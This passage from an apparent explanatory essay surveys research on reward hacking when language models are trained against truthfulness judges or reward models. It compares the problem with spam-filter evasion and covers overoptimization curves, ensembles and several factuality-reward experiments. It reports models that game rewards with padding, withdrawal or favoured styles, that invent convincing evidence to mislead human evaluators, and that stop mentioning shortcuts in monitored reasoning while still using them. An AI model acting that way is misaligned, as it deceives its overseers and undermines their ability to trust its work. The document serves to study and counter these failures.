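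The example does not specify where the generator's costs come from. Some come from helpfulness and other rewards, and the KL penalty adds another for departing from the starting model's behavior. If the generator always gives a kind of answer that the starting model gave with probability p, the penalty is β × ln(1/p). At β = 0.1, that is 0.69 for an evasion that the starting model wrote once in a thousand answers, and 0.23 for a truthful answer that it wrote once in ten. The penalty for telling the truth is therefore small when the starting model already tends to tell it.

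Training has difficulty reaching rare answers even without a KL penalty. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified language model trained by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO. They prove that if the judge mis-scores only answers that are rare enough at the start of training, its mistakes barely affect training over a given period. The longer the training, the rarer those answers must be for this to hold. Spammers don't have this limitation, because they can use Lowd and Meek's procedure to search for unusual messages that pass the filter.

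Shang and colleagues also prove that common answers with middling scores can delay training for arbitrarily long, even when better answers exist. For example, a generator that often hedges and rarely tells the truth might learn to hedge more, even if the judge scores the truth higher. Some errors in a judge can then be useful, because scoring middling answers too low can speed up progress towards the best ones.

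Developers can also directly set how a model is scored for declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the test instructions, giving one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. In the training experiments of *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Those experiments based rewards on questions with checkable answers, whereas a learned judge can apply such a scheme only as well as it recognizes wrong answers.

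### How a generator differs from a spammer

A spammer has to keep the offer in the message while changing it to evade the filter, but training against a truthfulness judge alone does not require a generator to keep any falsehood. A falsehood will persist only if the true answer is harder to find during training or the judge scores the falsehood at least as well.

Other rewards can favour inaccurate answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a reward model trained on their choices can favour detailed fabrication. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, analyse this with an economic model of an employee who divides limited effort among tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the reward model overvalues pleasing the user relative to accuracy,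 their model predicts too much effort on pleasing, which would appear as flattery and agreement, and too little on qualities the reward does not measure. Wang and Huang call reward hacking structurally inevitable, but their theorem compares the trained model with an ideal one, so training could still make a generator more truthful than it was.

A generator also gets richer feedback than a spammer, who sees only that a message was blocked. A numerical score shows which of two rejected answers came closer to passing, so training can move the generator gradually towards an evasion.

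However, the developer controls both the model and the judge, and can stop training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, as an imperfect reward is optimized more strongly, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. If quality rises and then falls, there is a single best stopping point. The theorem covers methods whose strength depends on one setting, and a full training run is more complex. The developer also cannot find the best stopping point from the judge's score, because the score keeps rising after true quality begins to fall.

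Finding that point takes evidence from outside the training loop. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that reliable improvement always depends on such evidence. Developers could hold out a second judge that never contributes to the reward, which a mail provider could not do with a filter it used to block mail. But a second judge with the same blind spots as the first will miss the same evasions. The held-out judge also loses its independence if developers use it to choose among many training runs, because selection, according to Wahi, is a form of optimization that can exploit an evaluator's mistakes.

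Human labels avoid some of these problems, but they cost far more than spam reports, which recipients provide for free. By ordinary statistical standards, reliably detecting a fall in truthfulness from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100 checked answers from before the fall and another 1,100 from after it. A developer who wants to know when to stop training needs a fresh set of checked answers at each point they measure.

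### Six predictions

The predictions below are inferences from these models and the history of spam filtering. None of them appears in this form in the papers discussed here.

1. If a generator already gives the true answer fairly often and no other reward favours the falsehood, training against a judge that usually prefers the truth will at first make the generator more truthful. A fall in independently measured truthfulness from the start of such training would count against this.

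2. A judge's errors on answers that the generator commonly writes will predict evasion better than the judge's accuracy on a fixed benchmark. Developers could test this by training copies of one generator against several judges and comparing how well each measure predicts the results.

3. If a judge gets better at catching falsehoods but still passes vague or empty answers, withdrawal will replace much of the evasion, especially on questions the generator cannot answer reliably. Marking down non-answers will then produce more truth on questions it can answer and more falsehood on those it cannot. The prediction fails if truth replaces most of the evasion without any penalty for non-answers.

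4. When another reward favours falsehood, evasion will persist until the judge's true positive rate is high enough for the expected loss to outweigh that reward, and will then drop sharply. For questions of similar difficulty, a slow decline in proportion to the true positive rate would count against the cost model.

5. Longer on-policy training against a fixed judge, or a weaker KL penalty, will widen the gap between that judge's scores and those of a held-out judge of a different type. Off-policy training on a fixed set of texts will widen it less. If both judges' scores keep rising together under heavy on-policy training, the prediction is wrong.

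6. Retraining the judge on the generator's latest answers will restore its accuracy on evasions already found, but new ones will appear as training continues. If developers discard the older examples, some of the old evasions will return. A judge that needed only one round of retraining to stay accurate through a long run would count against this.

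## Experiments on optimizing against reward models

Two of the predictions above are that a generator should become more truthful early in training, and that the judge's score should later diverge from the truth. The first measurements of this pattern come from reward models that score an answer's general quality, of which truthfulness is only a part.

Tracing the pattern requires knowing the true quality of answers at many points in training, and paying people to judge them all is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels.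 Then they optimized a generator to score well with one of the smaller models and tracked the gold score of its answers, which played no part in the optimization.

They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the generator unchanged. It samples n answers to each prompt and keeps the one the small reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning, the loop described earlier, repeatedly adjusts the generator.

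### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the generator by the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized generator and the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n, so it depends only on the number of answers. Two simple formulas fit the results:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

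Gold scores are scaled so that the starting model averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation of gold scores. In both formulas, α determines the initial improvement and β determines how strongly the curve bends back down. Gao and colleagues estimated both from their data, and the values differ between reward models.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The best-of-n curve then peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and the gold score is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. Reaching that point takes about 147 answers per prompt.

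| Answers sampled per prompt | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, most of the improvement comes from the first ten answers, and even the best of 60,000 is better than an ordinary answer from the starting model. The small reward model's own score would keep rising all the way down the table.

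The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α at 0.6 and β at 0.2, d is about 7.4, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 55. Reinforcement learning generally needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to improve answers, or make them worse, by the same amount. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data for only up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000.

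### Why quality rises before it falls

Part of the gap between the two scores comes from ordinary noise. If the small model's score is the true quality plus random error, choosing answers with high scores also favors answers whose errors happened to be positive. When quality and error vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, the expected true quality of an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point above average. Noise of this kind makes progress look larger than it is, but it cannot make true quality fall as the score rises.

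Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. Optimization then makes answers longer even after extra length stops improving them.

In these experiments, quality rose at first. Many of the changes that raise a generator's score with a reasonably good reward model also improve its answers. The arms race between spammers and filters has no similar period of improvement, because a spam message that newly gets past a filter makes the recipient worse off, however little the spammer had to change. Someone who knew only the history of spam might therefore expect quality to fall from the start of training. The initial rise supports the prediction of early improvement, though for general quality rather than truthfulness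 specifically.

The gold model is also only a stand-in for the truth. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the small reward model scored the usual one, "A sponge", highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the small model scored a sentence about tornadoes highest, at almost four times the sponge's score, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Out of 30,000, the small model scored an answer about potholes highest, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge. If the small models learned some of the gold model's mistakes from its labels, the gold score would count those mistakes as quality.

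### Reward model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. As they grew, β fell smoothly, while α hardly changed for reinforcement learning. Small changes in β can have a large effect. In the reinforcement-learning example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 would double the peak gold score from 1.5 to 3.0 and move the peak from a distance of 7.4 to 20.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 labelled pairs. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Quadrupling the number of pairs improved the reward models, while training four times on the same pairs did not. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses this problem by treating the number of labelled pairs and the distance from the starting model as separate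 variables.

Generator size had little effect on over-optimization in these experiments. A generator with 6 billion parameters improved less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was nearly the same. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this finding rests on only two sizes, and cites other work in which more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards, getting higher scores but worse true results. Gao and colleagues thought their generators were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. Current generators are far more capable than those of 2022, so the curves show the general pattern of over-optimization more reliably than its magnitude.

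The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, a generator trained with the penalty got a higher score from the small reward model but not a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a weaker penalty leads to more evasion mainly because it lets the generator move further from the starting model, and a developer who knew when to stop training could do without the penalty.

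### Training on a fixed set of preferences

Direct preference optimization, the off-policy method introduced earlier, doesn't use a reward model to score new answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the problem still occurs with this method and two related ones, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained generators with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and varied how far each could move from the starting model. They measured true quality as the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than a human-written one.

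Quality again rose and then fell as the generators moved further from their starting points. When the limit on this movement was loose, quality often peaked after a quarter of the training data. The smallest generator began to worsen almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting for the generators' tendency to write longer summaries did not remove the decline.

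Off-policy training can go wrong in this way because it only compares the two answers in each pair. The optimizer can widen the gap between their probabilities while making both less likely. Some other answers, which nobody has compared, must then become more likely.

Rafailov and colleagues' results show that off-policy training still produces a gap. They did not run on-policy training for comparison, so their results leave open whether the off-policy gap is smaller.

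### Ensembles and the errors they share

One remedy is to score each answer with several reward models, called an ensemble, in the hope that a trick that earns a high score from one will not work on the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests three ways of combining the scores. The table applies them to two invented answers.

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest score | Average minus half the variance |
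|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.4 from each | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Evasive | 1.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The average of the five reward models' scores is still higher for the evasive answer than for the sound one, because one model overrates the evasive answer by enough to outweigh the other four. Taking the lowest score instead, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagree, ranks the sound answer higher.

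Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with openly available models. In some of the experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels, because people often disagree about which answer is better. With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious methods prevented any decline for up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Ensembles raised the final gold score over that of single reward models by as much as 30% with clean labels and 75% with a quarter of the labels reversed. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final answers noticeably worse.

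The five reward models in these ensembles started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of their training data and a few initial values. To get more variety, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023, *Helping or Herding?*) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. For each task, they turned each language model into five reward models, giving 25 for each task and size.

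The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. At the largest of the three sizes, their accuracy in comparing summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time when each picked the best of 16 summaries, and reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. Similar benchmark scores are therefore little help in predicting what a generator will learn from each reward model.

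This supports the prediction that benchmark accuracy poorly predicts how well a judge resists evasion. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence against that prediction, because reward models that did equally well on held-out pairs also held up about equally well under optimization. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that evaluators with stronger reasoning are not necessarily more robust when a generator optimizes against them.

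Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members shared pretraining, and that both beat single reward models. But no ensemble removed some faults. Language models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Those trained for factual consistency with a source article wrote summaries that were too short, which is a form of withdrawal because a shorter summary makes fewer claims that could contradict the article.

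*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles can remove independent errors but not shared ones. For example, if five judges make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error of their average has a standard deviation of only 0.22. But if all five also overrate short answers by 0.3, their average overrates them by 0.3 too, and adding more judges with the same bias would not reduce it. A held-out judge has the same limit if it shares its pretraining or its labels with the judge used for the reward.

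### Rare answers with enormous scores

A KL penalty may also fail to stop a generator from exploiting a very rare mistake by the reward model. Suppose the starting model writes some worthless answer once in a billion times, and the reward model wrongly scores it at 10,000. A generator that gives this answer 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by 100. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15, and its answers are slightly worse on average.

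*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can happen when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of ever larger errors falls more slowly than exponentially. Some generators can then earn unlimited reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, loosening the penalty makes the ideal generator more and more useful, without limit. This result does not contradict the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured, because a reward model that overrates long answers makes larger errors where quality is falling, so its errors are related to quality.

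Kwa and colleagues searched for answers with extreme scores from existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. Truthfulness judges that score answers between 0 and 1 have an additional safeguard, because no single error can exceed 1. Using the judge's log-odds as the reward would remove that limit, and even a bounded score does not prevent ordinary evasion.

### When training makes people easier to fool

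Gold models cannot show whether optimized answers would also fool people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, the generator chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one they trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one they trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because their evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests. After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each reading answer with the story in front of them,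 and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in share of answers approved | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Mistaken judgements, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
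| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The trained generators invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent as long as before on answers to the reading questions and slightly longer on the programs, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues used correctness itself as the reward, the generators gave more correct answers and misled people much less often.

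Many researchers cited this as evidence that standard training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. The generator received only the beginning of the story, which in 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. In Chandna and colleagues' own runs with the original settings, the trained generator chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

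They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the whole story. They also replaced the Llama 2 generator with the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they withheld part of the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy no longer fell, but it stayed close to chance. Providing the full story therefore accounted for most of the gain.

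The replication does not overturn all of the original findings. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain with the task-specific reward model. About a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this and similar faults explained most of the effect there. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen's team said that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source.

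That defence describes weak judges reasonably well, but it changes what the experiment is about. The generator usually could not find the right answer and the judge could not recognize it, so persuasive writing was almost the only way to raise the score. Once both had the story, telling the truth became the easier way to raise the score, even with a reward model trained on general preferences. The cost model in the previous section would predict this result, which also fits the prediction of early improvement. The programming result is better evidence that evasion can also fool people, because most of its problem descriptions were complete.

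### Training on written reasoning

Evasion can also appear in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed the run to estimate how such training affects shortcuts, or ways of earning reward without doing the task as intended, such as exploiting a weakness in the grading.

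During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so it still mentioned most of them. In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run.

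The effect resembles that of a spam filter that looks for incriminating words, although the run did not test a truthfulness judge. A spammer who drops those words may lose part of the pitch, but the model could drop them from its reasoning and still use the shortcut in its solution.

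## Experiments that reward models for factuality

Several research groups have trained language models with rewards for factuality itself. These experiments most directly test whether training a generator against a truthfulness judge makes it more truthful. Most of the judges check an answer's claims against evidence, like a spam filter that visits the linked site as well as reading the message.

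### How a factuality reward is computed

A typical claim-checking judge extracts an answer's claims, retrieves evidence on each one and labels it as supported or unsupported. The simplest way to combine these labels into a score is factual precision, the number of supported claims divided by the total. Chen and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for factuality learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. If the reward also counts the number of supported claims, a model can raise its score by adding accurate but irrelevant ones. In the extreme case Chen and colleagues describe, a model recites the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

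Their own reward has three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The λ term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before. The μ term rewards relevance and general quality, which a language model judges by comparing the answer with one from a reference model. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. In the main experiment, λ was 0 and μ was 0.1.

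Amatya, Setty and colleagues point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) that, because of the added 1, an answer with more claims scores higher at the same precision, even when λ is 0. The table applies the formula to invented answers about knuckle cracking, assuming that only the relevant, true answers beat the reference.

| Answer | Supported claims / total | Precision | Reward |
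|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant true claim | 1/1 | 100% | 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60 |
| Two relevant true claims | 2/2 | 100% | 0.67 + 0.10 = 0.77 |
| Two false claims and 18 filler claims | 18/20 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Ten relevant true claims | 10/10 | 100% | 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01 |

A generator with ten relevant facts available scores highest by stating them. With only two, it scores higher by padding a falsehood with true statements than by being truthful. The padding works like a good-word attack, except that the added material has to be true.

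### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues first trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate its own most precise answers to 3,000 questions (supervised fine-tuning), then trained it on about 4,000 more with a version of GRPO. The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

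| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

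The reward that produced the highest precision also produced the lowest win rate. When Chen and colleagues examined those answers, they found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term to a reward that had only the precision term lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 10.9 points. Even the precision term alone raised the number of supported claims, perhaps because of the added 1.

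Chen and colleagues also trained off-policy, using DPO on fixed pairs of answers that differed in precision but had similar lengths. Precision reached 67.8%, but the win rate fell to 37.8%, compared with 43.5% for the closest on-policy run, which used the precision term alone. This is evidence against the prediction that off-policy training produces a smaller gap between the judge's score and an independent one, but it is weak because a win rate measures usefulness more than truth.

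In the main experiment, the number of unsupported claims halved while the number of supported claims rose by 23%. The final test used different judges from those used in training. Llama-3.3-70B extracted and checked the claims during training, while the test used the models from the original VeriScore. The relevance judge in training was the 8-billion-parameter starting model, a much weaker judge than GPT-4o. The change of judges makes it less likely that the generator had merely learned one judge's quirks. But both claim checkers relied on web search, so a falsehood repeated on web pages could pass both. Chen and colleagues say they did not have people check the results because of the cost, an estimated $4 per answer.

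### Pass or fail for the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaced the graded score with a binary one. A language model compares the whole answer with passages from web pages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Filler claims cannot make up for a detected falsehood, just as good words could not get a message past the spam filters that blocked a message if any part of it was spam.

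But the same rule always gives "I don't know" the full reward of 1, while other answers earn it only when they are right, so the reward alone never favours answering. The incentive to answer comes from the KL penalty. Under the ideal solution described earlier, answers that score 0 become rare, and answers that score 1 keep their original proportions to one another. A generator that usually answers a question correctly would therefore still usually answer it rather than decline.

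Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter version on PopQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Some of the shares were calculated from the published error and refusal rates.

| Test | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
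| PopQA, after training | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before training | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after training | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

On PopQA, the trained model gave about 44 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and between two and three fewer correct ones. When the researchers told it to guess instead of declining, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. It had learned when to decline, with almost no change in how often it could find the right answer.

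Long answers changed in a similar way. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Across two sets of long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Training on a VeriScore reward reduced it to 40.6%, and training on a language model's rating of general quality raised it to 65.4%.

The binary reward lets a false claim pass if the retrieved passages do not mention its subject. The researchers fetched the source pages in advance, using a reference answer as the search query, so false claims about anything outside that answer may be more likely to pass. A shift towards such claims would have raised the error rate on the final test, because that test used different models, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, and counted a claim as correct only if evidence supported it. The large fall in errors on that test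 is good evidence that the generator had not simply moved to falsehoods that are hard to check.

Other versions were easier to exploit. When the researchers measured the share of claims that no passage contradicted, the generator wrote accurate but less relevant statements. When the verifier rated factuality from 0 to 10, the generator exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the evasion seen with text-only spam filters, but the researchers do not report how many falsehoods the style helped get past the verifier.

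With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), the binary reward produced short, uninformative answers, while β = 0.003 kept the answers informative. The researchers also stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, so their finding that the model remained useful depends partly on this stopping rule.

A score for the whole answer also doesn't show which claim was wrong. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) addresses this by checking each sentence of the model's reasoning against supplied evidence. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence implies it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. Training can then discourage a false sentence even when the final answer is right.

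### A truthfulness model that needs no search

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, KLCF, that avoids searching during training. KLCF first samples eight answers to each question from the original model and checks their claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims become a checklist of about 11 facts per question. KLCF also trains a truthfulness model on both the supported and refuted claims, and this model then scores new claims without looking anything up.

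The reward combines three measures. Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. Checklist precision is the same share, but leaves out the facts that the answer omits. The third measure is the average truthfulness score of all the answer's claims. For example, an answer that gets six of 11 facts right, contradicts one and omits four has a recall of 0.55 and a checklist precision of 0.86. If its average truthfulness score is 0.70, the three measures, weighted ¼, ¼ and ½, add up to 0.70. Smaller terms for general quality, length and format are then added.

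The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B. Precision and recall come from LongWiki, a test of long answers based on Wikipedia. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 100%. Win rates are against the original model on another test, LongFact, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist measures | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
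| Checklist and truthfulness model | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness model | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |

The bottom row is the nearest equivalent here to training against a text-only judge. The truthfulness model retrieves no evidence, so the generator could in principle have learned to word false claims more convincingly. Instead, precision rose sharply in the separate check against documents. But recall fell from the equivalent of about 21 supported claims to about 12, so much of the improvement came from saying less. Adding the checklist removed the incentive to omit facts, because each omission lowered the score.

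The checks in this study are only partly independent. The training labels and one of the other factuality tests used the same July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. LongWiki is a better test because it uses its own documents, but the same language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the facts in every test. The truthfulness model also learned only from claims that the original model had made. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method could reinforce the original model's errors.

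### Independent attempts to repeat the gains

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained four models with the two search-based rewards as baselines for their own method. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over five tests, so an answer must be both accurate and detailed to score well. GPT-5 checked the claims in the answers.

| Model | Before | Three-part reward | Binary reward |
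|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The gain for Llama gives some independent support to Chen and colleagues, who had trained a model of the same family and size. The results for Qwen3-8B are harder to reconcile with the original experiment, in which training with the binary reward removed about three-quarters of the false claims from the model's biographies and almost none of the true ones. That should have raised F1 on biographies considerably, but Luo and colleagues measured a change from 39.90 to 40.05. They used different training questions and a different claim checker, and researchers may put less effort into tuning baselines than into their own method.

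That method uses supervised training instead of a reward. The model learns to mark steps in its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and to write its answer from the reliable ones. After further training guided by a larger model, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6 and its answers were 63% shorter. A baseline that taught the same model to decline questions cut its score from 65.6 to 30.2.

Amatya and colleagues made the broadest attempt to repeat published gains. They contacted the researchers who developed five methods, rebuilt each method as closely as they could, and compared all five on the same starting model.

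| Method | What the training favours | Type |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | The more precise of two answers | Off-policy |
| FactAlign | Answers whose F1 exceeds the model's own average, and supported sentences | Off-policy, with new samples between rounds |
| KnowRL | A correct short answer (+2) or a refusal (+1) over a wrong answer (−1), plus format and factual reasoning | On-policy |
| FactGRPO | The three-part reward of Chen and colleagues | On-policy |
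| FAITH | Correct short answers and suitable refusals, depending on what the model seems to know | On-policy |

None of the five experiments reproduced in full. FLAME improved factuality, as its paper reported, but its answers won 37.7% of comparisons with those of a conventionally trained model, compared with 51.2% in the paper. The released FactAlign model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported claims than its starting model. When Amatya and colleagues retrained FactAlign, its score fell, but they had left out a set of general training data that the original experiments also suggest is necessary. FAITH gained 0.33 points of precision, compared with 1.20 for the corresponding published version.

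The FactGRPO training ran for 400 steps, about a tenth as many as in the original experiment. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. The number of supported claims fell slightly.

### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method they compared. The table shows results for 490 biographies and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For relevant precision, a claim counts as supported only if it also addresses the question.

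| Method | Claims per biography | Supported | Precision | Relevant precision | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

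No method gave a substantial gain over the untrained model. FAITH's higher relevant precision was statistically significant but came from answers with very few claims. FactGRPO had a small significant gain in F1 on biographies, from 0.325 to 0.342, when the researchers excluded irrelevant claims. That gain was no longer significant when they changed the number of claims that counts as full recall.

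These results are stronger evidence about how well the methods transfer than about what happens when a generator fully optimizes a factuality reward. The model was small, and the researchers trained only adapters (small sets of added weights) instead of the whole network. They ran each method once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. In the original-setup run of FactGRPO, the average reward barely rose, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so this run cannot show whether a large increase would make the answers more truthful or more evasive. Luo and colleagues gained more than six points on a similar Llama model, which also suggests that the short training explains part of the failure.

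By the time Amatya and colleagues wrote up the study, only the FAITH researchers had replied. They supplied training data for a final correction stage that the reproduction had omitted, and confirmed that their configuration for Llama 3 was lost. The study may be missing the other groups' explanations for the discrepancies.

### Filler claims, one-word answers and refusals

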